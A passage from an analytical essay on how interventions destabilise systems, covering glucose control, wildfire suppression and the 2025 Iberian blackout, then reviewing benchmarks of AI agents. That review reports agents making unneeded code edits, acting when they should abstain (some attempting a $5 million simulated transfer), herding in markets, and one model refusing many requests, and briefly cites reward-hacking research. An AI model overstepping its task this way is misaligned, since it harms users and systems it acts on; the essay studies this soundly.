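Tight control led to about one extra death for every 38 patients. The average morning reading in that group was still above the top of the target range, yet far more of its patients fell to dangerously low levels. This kind of overshoot doesn't show up in an average, and a lower target leaves a smaller safety margin for it.

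Severe episodes of low blood sugar probably can't account for all the extra deaths under tight control. Tight control led to severe episodes in an additional 6.3% of patients and deaths in an additional 2.6%. To explain all those deaths, about four in ten of the additional severe episodes would have to have killed someone who would otherwise have lived. Milder episodes may have contributed, since patients who had them also died more often. But severely low blood sugar was associated with a higher risk of death even in patients who had received no insulin, so it is partly a sign of how ill someone is.

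Patients in the trial's looser group also got insulin when their blood sugar rose too high, so the result supports a weaker intervention over a stronger one but doesn't show how patients would have done with none. The best strength may also vary between hospitals. ClinCalc notes that NICE-SUGAR patients received less intravenous feeding than those in the Belgian trials, which may help explain why tight control had looked better in the Belgian trials.

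### Steadiness and resilience

The CAST drugs made the heart steadier but less resilient. Steadiness is how little a system varies from day to day, and anyone with a record of the system can measure it. Resilience is how large a shock the system can survive, which people can learn only by testing it deliberately or seeing what happens when a large shock comes.

Suppose a system usually deviates by about 2 and collapses if it ever deviates by more than 10. A controller cuts the usual deviation to 1, but the system loses some of its capacity to recover, and the limit falls to 5. The limit is still five times the usual deviation, and the record looks twice as good as before, but a shock of 7 would now make the system collapse when previously it would have survived.

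Holling and Meffe (1996) argue in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* that controlling an ecosystem to keep it stable usually makes it more fragile. In their account, an agency tries to hold a troublesome variable steady, such as fires, floods or insect numbers, and at first it succeeds. But the natural variation it removes had kept the ecosystem resilient, so the ecosystem becomes more vulnerable to outside shocks. Encouraged by its success, the agency stops monitoring the wider system and concentrates on controlling the variable more cheaply. Meanwhile, people build homes and businesses that depend on the control, and they demand more of it. When a large shock comes, it does far more damage than the disturbances the agency had prevented.

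The argument combines two claims, that suppressing variation makes an ecosystem less resilient and that success leads its managers to stop monitoring it. Either can be true without the other. An agency that kept monitoring, for example, might notice the loss of resilience and adjust in time. Holling and Meffe's "Golden Rule" is that managers should keep the types and ranges of natural variation that are critical to a system's resilience.

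The rule is hard to apply because a manager has to know which variation is critical. Holling and Meffe give some guidance on when command and control fails. The approach assumes that a problem is well-bounded, fairly simple and roughly linear, and they expect trouble when managers apply it to complex natural systems they understand poorly. But almost any failure can be blamed on complexity afterwards. *The Pathology of Command and Control*, an attempt to state the theory formally, says that even the theory's founding works express it inconsistently and informally, which makes it hard to test.

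### Putting out every wildfire

Wildfire suppression shows how intervention can destabilize a system that is stable when left alone. In many dry forests, frequent mild fires burn off dead wood and undergrowth while most of the large trees survive. These fires help keep the forest stable. Putting them out lets fuel build up until a fire starts that firefighters cannot control.

Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, identify a second effect that would occur even if no fuel built up. Firefighters succeed mostly in mild weather. *The fire suppression bias*, a general-audience account of the research, reports that the US Forest Service stops nearly 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres. The remaining 1% are typically extreme and account for 98% of the area burned. Suppression therefore removes mild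 fires and leaves severe ones, a pattern the researchers call the suppression bias.

A simulation separated this bias from the effects of fuel build-up and climate change. Over a human lifespan, the bias had a larger modeled impact than either of those factors alone. In the simulation, fires became more severe on average, and the burned area grew faster over time than fuel or climate would explain. Suppression still reduced the total area burned, according to the University of Montana's *New UM Study Reveals Unintended Consequences of Fire Suppression* (2024).

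A made-up example shows how all of these can be true together. Suppose mild fires kill 20% of the trees where they burn and extreme fires kill 80%. Suppose also that firefighters prevent 90% of mild burning but only 10% of extreme burning. A warmer climate then turns some mild fires into extreme ones. Areas are in thousands of acres, and the "trees killed" column gives the equivalent area with every tree killed.

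| | Mild fires | Extreme fires | Total burned | Trees killed | Average share of trees killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 60 | 40 | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| Suppression | 6 | 36 | 42 | 30 | 71% |
| Warmer, no suppression | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Warmer, suppression | 5 | 45 | 50 | 37 | 74% |

Under suppression, the average fire is much more severe, and warming increases the total burned area by 19%, whereas without suppression warming doesn't change the total. But suppression also saves trees in both climates. It makes the average fire more severe by removing the mildest fires from the average. That alone isn't destabilization in the sense used here, because the forest as a whole is better off than it would be without intervention.

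Suppression does net harm only if the unburned fuel makes later fires larger or hotter. In the example's cooler climate, the extreme fires would have to burn about 50% more area, 53.5 instead of 36, before suppression killed as many trees as it saved. Whether a real forest has passed that point depends on its type and history. Some forests naturally burn rarely and severely, so a few decades of suppression change them much less. Whether suppression does net harm also depends on how harm is measured. Someone who values a varied landscape will object to losing the mild fires even if fewer trees die overall.

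The evidence for the suppression bias comes from a model, so it depends on how well that model represents fire. The selection effect follows almost directly from firefighters being better at stopping easy fires, but its size over a century is much less certain.

After decades of fire suppression, forests still need some intervention. If left to burn, they would not return to their earlier state, just as removing the cattle from Holling's overgrazed grassland didn't bring back the grass, and the fires could reach towns. Kreider and colleagues recommend intervening less often and more selectively, by managing wildfires so that they burn safely in low and moderate conditions and still fighting fires in dangerous weather.

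### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, cutting off about 55 million people. In the half hour before, operators had acted to stop two oscillations, and their actions raised the voltage. The grid then failed because the voltage was too high. The evidence is mixed on whether this was a case of harmful intervention.

Generators connected to the same grid can swing against one another, like weights joined by springs. The damping ratio describes how quickly these swings fade. At a ratio of 8%, each swing is about 60% as large as the one before, and at 2% it is about 88% as large. At zero the swings continue indefinitely, and below zero they grow.

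Voltage is a separate problem. It depends on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment lowers the voltage nearby when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it produces reactive power. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one can produce it (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*).

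The first oscillation began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes. Investigators traced it to the controls of one plant, which they did not name. The second, from 12:19 to about 12:22, was a known pattern in which Iberian generators swing against those in eastern Europe. Spanish operators responded with measures they had agreed in advance with their French counterparts.

| Action | How it helps against oscillations | Effect on voltage |
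|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting 10 transmission lines | Ties the generators together more firmly | Raises it, as each line carries less |
| Reducing exports to France | Reduces the strain on weak links | Raises it, as lines carry less |
| Disconnecting reactors, coils that absorb reactive power | Restores voltage that dipped during the swings | Raises it |
| Setting a direct-current link to France to constant power | Stops the link from responding to the swings | No direct effect |

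*Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) counts 11 lines and reports that damping rose from near zero to about 6% after the first oscillation and about 4% after the second. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, estimated a damping ratio close to zero in the periods it examined during the oscillations, and concluded that the measures were relatively ineffective. The two findings may refer to different moments, since EPRI's covers the oscillations themselves and the paper's includes the recovery.

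The first success was also short-lived. Exports to France had risen again by 12:15, which undid part of the correction and recreated the conditions for the second oscillation (Cai, 2026, *Grid-Forming Control for Power System Oscillation Damping*).

By 12:32 the oscillations had died down and the voltage on the main grid was below 420 kilovolts, well under the Spanish limit of 435. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. These plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the reduction removed about 100 megavars of absorption, just when the grid needed more.

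At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, which removed 355 megawatts of generation and another 165 megavars of absorption. The voltage rose further, and more plants disconnected to prevent damage. Each disconnection removed more absorption and raised the voltage for the remaining plants. In terms of the small model, the multiplier had gone above 1. The grid collapsed less than 90 seconds after the first disconnections.

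An automatic defense made the last seconds before the blackout slightly worse. When the frequency fell, it began cutting off customers, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. But the underlying problem was high voltage, and cutting off customers raised it further. Bialek adds that blocking this response would not have prevented the blackout.

### How much blame the operators' actions deserve

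ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors. The panel found that the measures damped the oscillations and "naturally" led to higher voltage, which was still within the operational range. Its diagram of causes includes lighter line loading after these measures, renewable plants that didn't respond to voltage, conventional plants that controlled it poorly, and protective devices set to disconnect too early. The panel doesn't give percentages for how much each factor contributed, and its report was not meant to assign liability.

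The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's view that the key phenomenon was "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system". Bialek puts more weight on the operators' actions, writing that they caused a significant rise in voltage and led plants to disconnect.

The panel's reading fits the timeline better. The first disconnections came ten minutes after the second oscillation ended. The voltage was within limits for most of that time, and a new disturbance occurred in between. The operators' actions used up some of the safety margin, but there is no estimate of how much margin there would have been without them. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), the panel couldn't even establish why most of the plants in one group of disconnections had tripped. Albustami and Taha reproduced the mechanism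 in a simulated network of 2,000 nodes, which confirms only that such a cascade can happen.

Damping of the oscillations was near zero, so it is unclear whether the grid would have been stable if nobody had acted. In a passage quoted in Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*, Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, accepts that its measures raise voltage but considers them necessary to correct an oscillation.

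The swings broke none of the criteria that European operators use to classify incidents, but this is weak evidence that they were harmless. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), which reprints that part of the final report, shows that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds. This didn't count as a voltage violation either, because the criterion requires more than 30 seconds.

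The 1996 blackout in the western United States is a better guide to the danger. On 10 August, a transmission line sagged into a tree and disconnected, and a protective device then disconnected a second line by mistake. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that the damping of a slow north–south swing fell from about 8% to 2%. After more lines were lost, swings on the lines between California and Oregon grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about 70 seconds, doubling roughly every 12 seconds, and the region blacked out. Several operators have since adopted procedures for reconnecting lines when dangerous oscillations occur. If Spanish operators had watched and waited, they would have risked their own oscillation growing in the same way.

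The same study suggests that the operators might have chosen their measures more selectively. In a standard test network, going from two connecting lines to four raised damping from 2.4% to 6.2% under heavy flows, but only from 4.9% to 5.3% under light flows. If that holds for real grids, reconnecting lines after exports have fallen may add little damping, while each energized line still raises the voltage. After taking one measure, operators would do well to check how much a second would add.

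In Iberia, the oscillations that the operators were correcting had eased by 12:22, and an agent judged only on oscillations would have received a perfect score at that point. Another variable got worse, so this was partly a side effect in the sense defined at the start. But the same operators were responsible for both variables, and the grid as a whole moved closer to collapse.

### A success, and a costly delay

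Reconnecting a line can work without any such drawback. On 6 April 2026, operators in the eastern United States took a 500-kilovolt line out of service to work on a switch. This left the surrounding area, which had several solar plants, only weakly connected to the rest of the grid. Voltage began to oscillate over a wide region, apparently because the plants' controllers interacted badly with the weakened network. The operators reconnected the line, and the oscillation died out.

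Venkatasubramanian and colleagues document this event with measurements. Its baseline is unusually clear because the same grid was stable with the line connected, oscillated without it, and stabilized again once the line was reconnected. The event is a good example of a successful intervention, but the choice was easy, since the operators only had to reverse their own latest action and return to a state they knew to be stable.

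Spain's worst mistake may have been a failure to act in the years before the blackout. Wind and solar plants can adjust their reactive power to hold the voltage steady, but Spanish rules didn't require it. UKERC reports that Red Eléctrica had identified the gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. Portugal already used its renewable plants above 1 megawatt for voltage control. Bialek writes that Portugal faced similar conditions that day and had no voltage problems until the Spanish collapse brought down its grid too.

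This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because the two grids differ in other ways, including their voltage limits, but it is better evidence about the blackout's causes than the order of events alone. Spain began authorizing voltage control by renewable plants in October 2025, about six months after the blackout.

Waiting also did harm on the day itself. About 58% of the capacity of Spain's reactors was connected at 12:32, and the rest could have absorbed more reactive power. But staff had to switch them by hand, and Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly. The Spanish grid needed faster and stronger intervention in that final minute, although slower and gentler intervention might have suited the half hour before.

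### Which cases people remember

All of these cases are famous, most of them because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often intervention does harm. Suppose 95 of every 100 interventions help and 5 do harm, and investigators write up half of the harmful ones but only one in a hundred of the helpful ones. Harmful interventions would then make up about 72% of the published record, although they are only 5% of all interventions.

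Successful prevention is especially easy to miss because nothing goes wrong. On 1 May 2025, three days after the blackout, the grid showed the same kind of oscillation between Iberia and eastern Europe. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, notes that no loss of generation was reported. Few people outside the industry have heard of this episode. UKERC cites an average of one or two major power outages worldwide each year, and the evidence suggests that operators mostly keep their systems stable.

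The record can also miss harmful interventions. People notice a blackout, but one additional death among 21 heart patients looks like bad luck. Without CAST, doctors might have considered flecainide a success because it made heart traces cleaner. The same could be true of any intervention that improves the number people watch but does its damage slowly or elsewhere, as economic stabilization might. So it isn't clear whether history makes intervention look more or less dangerous than it is.

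Trials avoid much of this problem within each study because the investigators count every patient in both groups, but it remains in the choice of what to study or remember. CAST and NICE-SUGAR became well known because their results were surprising. Treatments that work as expected are more common but attract less attention. A fairer test for grids would start from a complete log of oscillations, including those that operators ignored and those that faded before anyone could respond, and compare how each one ended.

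## Whether more capable AI agents intervene more forcefully

AI agents that overreach also attract more attention than agents that leave things alone, but here a fair count is easier to get. Researchers can give an agent hundreds of tasks, record every outcome and repeat the test with another model. Their results bear on a common argument that more capable agents are more likely to destabilize systems that are stable when left alone. The argument has four steps:

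1. More capable agents notice more deviations and have more ways to act on them.
2. Training rewards agents for acting.
3. More capable agents therefore act more often or correct more strongly.
4. Their grasp of delayed effects does not improve at the same pace.

If all four were true, the gain would rise while the stability limit stayed the same. The evidence supports only part of this. Agents often act when they should hold back, but more capable models are sometimes more restrained, and the settings people choose for an agent can matter more than the model. The best support for the conclusion comes from groups of agents, which can overcorrect together even if each one acts modestly.

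People often cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) for the argument. It trained agents on rewards that differed from what the designers wanted, varying model size, training time, and how finely the agents could observe and act. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the intended one, which in some cases dropped suddenly. But those agents had the wrong goal, so the result is evidence about reward hacking and provides little evidence about overcorrection. Experiments from 2025 and 2026, in which language models had a legitimate task, test the argument more directly.

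### What agents notice

The more an agent notices, the more chances it has to react to noise. If a stable system's readings follow a normal distribution, a controller that ignores readings within two standard deviations of the mean acts on about 5% of all readings, while one that ignores only those within one standard deviation acts on about 32%. An agent that applies the two-standard-deviation threshold to 100 independent, stable variables makes about five needless corrections at every step.

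An agent that notices a deviation sooner can correct it more safely, because a shorter delay raises the largest gain at which the system stays stable. Better observation therefore does harm only if the agent also responds to more of what it observes or responds more forcefully.

What an agent notices may depend less on its ability than on what its software displays. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two groups of trading agents that their own company ran. Agents in the later group could trade about 100 assets, but each turn their software showed them a short list of the day's biggest gainers, biggest losers and most traded assets. The listed assets made up 46.5% of the agents' purchases and short sales, compared with 8.9% if the agents had picked at random. The agents traded the third-biggest gainer, which was on the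 list, 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which wasn't.

### Acting when nothing needs doing

Coding agents regularly receive reports of bugs that somebody has already fixed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a test of how agents handle such reports. It uses 200 real bug reports, with the correct fix applied before the agent starts, so the right response is to leave the code alone. Changes to tests and documentation don't count against the agent. The five models tested (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B) made unneeded edits in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the latest entry in the project's history was the fix.

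The instructions had a strong effect on the two models that Gloaguen and colleagues tested further.

| Instruction | Unneeded edits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Unneeded edits, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no change if it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

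Asking agents to check for the bug first didn't change Sonnet's results and made GPT-5.4 mini's worse. The check helped only when the instructions also presented making no change as a success. More reasoning effort barely helped. Across four effort levels, the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no change rose from 61.5% to 65.8%, which is within the margin of error. In the main experiment, its rate at the highest level was 60.5%.

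Gloaguen and colleagues then gave the agents 150 bugs that a weaker model had tried and failed to fix, so the code still needed work. The next table compares how often the agents edited the code in the two situations.

| Model and instruction | Edited when the bug was fixed | Edited when the bug was only partly fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fix it or make no change | 19.5% | 18.7% |
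| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 39.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, fix it or make no change | 11.5% | 6.4% |

The agents edited no more often when the code was broken than when it was fine. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the needless edits as action bias, but that can't be the agents' only fault, because an agent with only that bias would rarely miss a needed edit. Permission to abstain made the agents less willing to edit in both situations and didn't help them tell the two apart. The comparison is a little unfair, since the partly fixed bugs were hard ones and a failed fix can look like a successful one. Still, if a controller acts as often on a working system as on a faulty one, a general instruction to be cautious can't solve the problem.

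Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested restraint over a wider range of work, such as booking travel, managing files and sending payments. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, while in the other a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory records, makes acting wrong. An agent that always acts gets half of the tasks right but never gets both tasks in a pair right. They tested 17 models: six from OpenAI, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, three Claude models, two Gemini models and six with openly available weights.

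| Model | Correct when action was due | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% |

Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better when it should hold back. No model got more than 59.5% of the pairs right.

The 21-point gap between the averages is partly due to poor communication. To pass, an agent had to refuse openly or ask a question. In 17.8% of the runs where agents should have abstained, they held back without saying so, which Liu and colleagues count as a failure.

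Models' skill at completing tasks was nearly unrelated to their restraint. A model that completed the version of a task that called for action was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back in the paired version that called for restraint (average correlation −0.10). Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting than earlier ones but worse at abstaining. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, correctly held back far more often than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash and was almost as good at acting when action was needed. These results don't fit a simple rule that greater capability either increases or removes the bias toward action.

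In the tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received that information from a tool, so failure to notice was not the main problem. Agents were also no more careful with actions that change something, where they abstained correctly in 58.5% of cases, than with requests for a report, where they did so in 61.8%. In one task, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

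Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training causes the needless edits, because most of the tasks used to train coding models require a change to the code. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on a different mix of tasks.

A needless edit or payment is also a single disturbance, and a stable system recovers from most of those. An edit would destabilize the system if it broke something, somebody reported the new fault, and the agent's next edit broke something else. Both benchmarks score each task separately, so they don't measure how often this happens. Developers have since released newer models, so the percentages may have changed.

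### Bias toward inaction

In other settings, language models are biased toward inaction. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to people and to language models, and the models favored inaction more strongly than the people did. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, and the results suggested that fine-tuning was the likely source. Researchers therefore attribute both the bias toward action and the bias toward inaction to training. Both explanations could be right, since developers reward chatbots and coding agents for different things.

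*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) separates a preference for inaction from a preference for a particular outcome by presenting each of its 218 dilemmas in two versions. In one version of a dilemma about an injured deer, a friend will put the deer out of its misery only if the driver who hit it asks. In the other, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that advises the driver to do nothing in both versions has chosen opposite outcomes for the deer, so it must prefer inaction itself. Lee and colleagues count advice to intervene in both versions as action bias.

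| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |

In all three model families, the larger model was less biased toward inaction. The main change was greater consistency, and action bias rose only in the Gemma family. Of the 13 models that Lee and colleagues tested, only Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 chose action both times more often than inaction both times.

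Reasoning had a larger effect here than on the bug reports. When the eight models in the main test reasoned step by step before answering, the average rate of inaction bias fell from 30% to 14%, but action bias rose from 6% to 14%, so part of the improvement came from replacing one bias with the other. These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues picked cases on which simulated philosophers from different schools disagreed. In a random sample from the full pool, inaction bias averaged 17%.

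An agent in charge of a warehouse or a power grid is more like a coding agent working on a bug report than a model judging a dilemma, because people deploy it to take actions.

### How strongly models correct

These tests measure how often agents act, but not how large their corrections are. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured gain directly in a simulated market for a single asset. A trader's gain is the size of its order per unit of difference between the asset's true value and its price. The true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders were language models, which saw the current price and an estimate of the true value, and the rest traded at random. The table shows results with only language models trading, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general test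 of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | MMLU-Pro score | Gain | Remaining gap between price and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72.4% | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The most capable model intervened least forcefully, the opposite of what the argument implies. But three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and the order could reflect how each company trains its models to handle risk.

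The more forceful models also kept the price closer to its true value, but the market's design made this result almost inevitable. Traders saw the current price, and their orders moved it immediately. If the price moves by δ for each unit of the average order, each round multiplies the gap between the price and its true value by 1 − δ × gain. As long as δ × gain is below 1, a higher gain closes the gap faster.

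Suppose δ is 0.5. The whole-loop gains are then 0.76 for Gemini, 0.63 for Haiku and 0.58 for Sonnet. Without delay, Gemini closes about three-quarters of the gap in each round and Sonnet a little over half. If the traders act on prices two rounds old, the largest stable gain for a system that stays where it is when left alone falls to 0.62. Gemini's market would then swing ever wider, Haiku's would do so very slowly, and only Sonnet's would settle, so the delay reverses the ranking without any change in the traders.

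The simulated market also isn't stable when left alone. Without the language models, only random orders move the price, and nothing brings it back to the true value. So intervention has an advantage here that it wouldn't have in a system that recovers by itself.

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues had all the language models read eight false comments every round, asserting that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price toward the asset's true value fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. If traders believe that an asset worth 100 is worth only 75, a higher gain brings the price down to 75 sooner. But Sonnet had the lowest gain in the first experiment and was wrong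 about the direction most often in the second, so a low gain doesn't prevent traders from being misled by false information.

Outside simulations, how forcefully an agent acts may depend more on the people who set it up than on the model. In the later group that Barton and colleagues describe, most agents ran on Qwen3.7-plus and traded with play money at live prices. Their users set a risk level from 1 to 5. Each step up added 0.425 to the agent's leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it. The agents did not adjust leverage to market conditions. Median leverage was 5 in both the calmest sixth of trades and the most volatile sixth, where volatility was 5.7 times as high.

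Positions that used a strategy of following recent price moves at the maximum trading frequency made up about 11% of all positions but 62% of forced liquidations. None of the 411 positions with the same strategy and a lower frequency setting were forcibly liquidated. Users chose these settings themselves, so the comparison doesn't prove that frequency was the cause. Agents that stated how far the price could move before liquidation took positions just as large as those that didn't.

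Barton and colleagues also replayed 416 recorded situations with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models and found no measurable difference in decision quality among the three. A prompt that urged restraint scored slightly better than others, and prompts under which agents intervened more tended to score worse, but the researchers call this result provisional.

### When modest corrections add up

If several agents correct the same deviation without accounting for one another, their gains add up. The next table applies this to the running model with a one-step delay, where the largest stable gain is 1.0. Each agent has a gain of 0.3.

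| Agents | Total gain | Variance, compared with no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 129% |
| 4 | 1.2 | Grows without limit |

One agent removes 60% of the variance, and a second adds no further benefit. With three agents the system is still stable but fluctuates more than if nobody acted, and a fourth makes it unstable. A company that tested only one agent would have no reason to expect trouble from four. This effect does not appear under the price rule that Ross and colleagues used, because the price responds to the average order, so adding more identical traders leaves the total gain unchanged.

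When agents respond to the same deviation, their corrections add up, but their errors add up only if they make the same ones. Ross and colleagues tested whether models share errors by giving 64 market situations to seven models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value, then measured how closely the remainder matched between models. Pairs of more capable models matched more closely. Capability and a shared developer together explained about half of the differences between pairs, but the shared developer made no significant contribution. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would give.

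For a single model, this remainder had a variance of 0.021. If the models' errors were independent, averaging ten models would reduce it to 0.002. But the models tend to err together, so averaging ten reduces it only to about 0.011, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.010. Buying agents from several companies may therefore protect a market less than one would hope.

Copies of one model can also act alike because the model is consistent. When Barton and colleagues had models choose a trade three times in the same situation, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of situations, and the two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. Consistency is usually desirable in an agent, but a thousand copies of the more consistent model would be more likely to make the same trade at once.

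The earlier group of agents, which all ran on Qwen3-235B, is an example of such a crowd. They traded real money in 12 small cryptocurrencies for three weeks. At one point, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same cryptocurrency within an hour. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. People also herd in such markets, and without a similar market without agents for comparison, it is unclear whether these agents made prices less stable.

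### Competing for a limited resource

Experiments with shared resources show the synchronized swings more clearly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents, all running on GPT-6 Luna, one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In one condition, the agents could see how many requests each server had received and turned away in the previous round, and all 12 groups behaved identically. All 16 agents chose A, the 10 that it turned away switched to B, and the 8 still waiting went back to A. The jobs took four rounds, though the servers could have finished them in two. Groups that couldn't see the counts finished sooner, because the agents that A had turned away mostly tried A again instead of switching to B together.

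Ezaki and colleagues then compared five models in a harder case. Server A had failed and recovered, nine jobs remained, and the two servers could complete eight of them in the last round. After learning that A was working, agents running on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request there and completed about six jobs. Agents on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favored the smaller server and completed 4.9. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 0.74, they would have completed an average of 7.4 jobs. Sol and Opus reasoned before they answered, but this did not spread their requests across the two servers.

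Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, raised the results for Sol and Gemini to about 7.4 jobs. Luna and Haiku still chose A almost every time. Opus refused a third of the requests in this condition, so its result is hard to interpret. When all the agents in a group received the same number, Sol did worse than with no number, so the benefit came from the differences between agents. Greater capability does not easily explain this benefit, since Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, benefited the most.

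In one direct comparison, smaller models overloaded a shared resource less often than larger ones. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had four agents decide in each round whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only two. More than two agents made requests in 72.5% of rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Four agents deciding by coin toss would have overloaded the resource in 31.25% of rounds.

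Mori and Johnson warn that the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts assigned to agents. Those prompts mattered more than model size. In games with three of the larger models and a single unit, overloads ranged from 25% of rounds when all the agents were told to be cautious to 89% when all were told to be optimistic.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) used seven agents built on GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, which are tiny models by current standards. More elaborate agents, which learned from results and in one version formed groups, overloaded a shared resource more often when it could serve fewer than about half of them, and less often when it could serve more. But the elaborate parts were code that Johnson added around the models, so the comparison doesn't test model capability. The simplest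 agents also had an advantage, because Johnson set their request rate to match the capacity exactly.

### Delayed effects

Language models can handle delay well when they design a controller instead of acting as one. *AI Control Scientist* (2026) reports that models passed nearly all tests on simple systems with a time delay when they could revise each design after feedback. Models working without feedback showed serious limits on more complex systems.

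Acting step by step seems to be harder. In the beer game, newer models generally over-ordered less than older ones, but they still failed to count all the goods they had ordered but not yet received. Seven of the models that Liu and colleagues tested canceled a flight, which they couldn't undo, before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

Ezaki and colleagues tested how agents treat old information. Server A had recovered, but the agents' report described its state two rounds earlier and still listed its capacity as zero. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions, whether or not the instructions included a reminder of how the report's timestamps worked. After the researchers explained that A could recover and gave each server's reading its own observation time, 58% of the Luna agents and 99% of the Haiku agents tried A. In a later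 run, only 21% of agents on GPT-6.1 Sol did, despite the model's additional reasoning. The agents that avoided A treated an old reading as if it described the present, as the bather in the shower does, although they did too little rather than too much.

In *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), a program sent a group of agents delayed corrections to their answers to numerical questions, with instructions to follow them and use no outside knowledge. The agents passed the corrections on, some models more exactly than others. But the program chose the size of the corrections, so any overcorrection came from the program. The paper says that its results don't establish a persistent oscillation, although its title suggests that late corrections make a group of agents oscillate.

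Nobody has yet compared weaker and stronger models on the same delayed system, both designing control rules and acting as the controller. If the difference between designing and acting holds up, a language model would be safer writing a control rule, testing it in simulation and leaving it running than choosing every correction itself.

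## Measuring and penalizing an agent's impact

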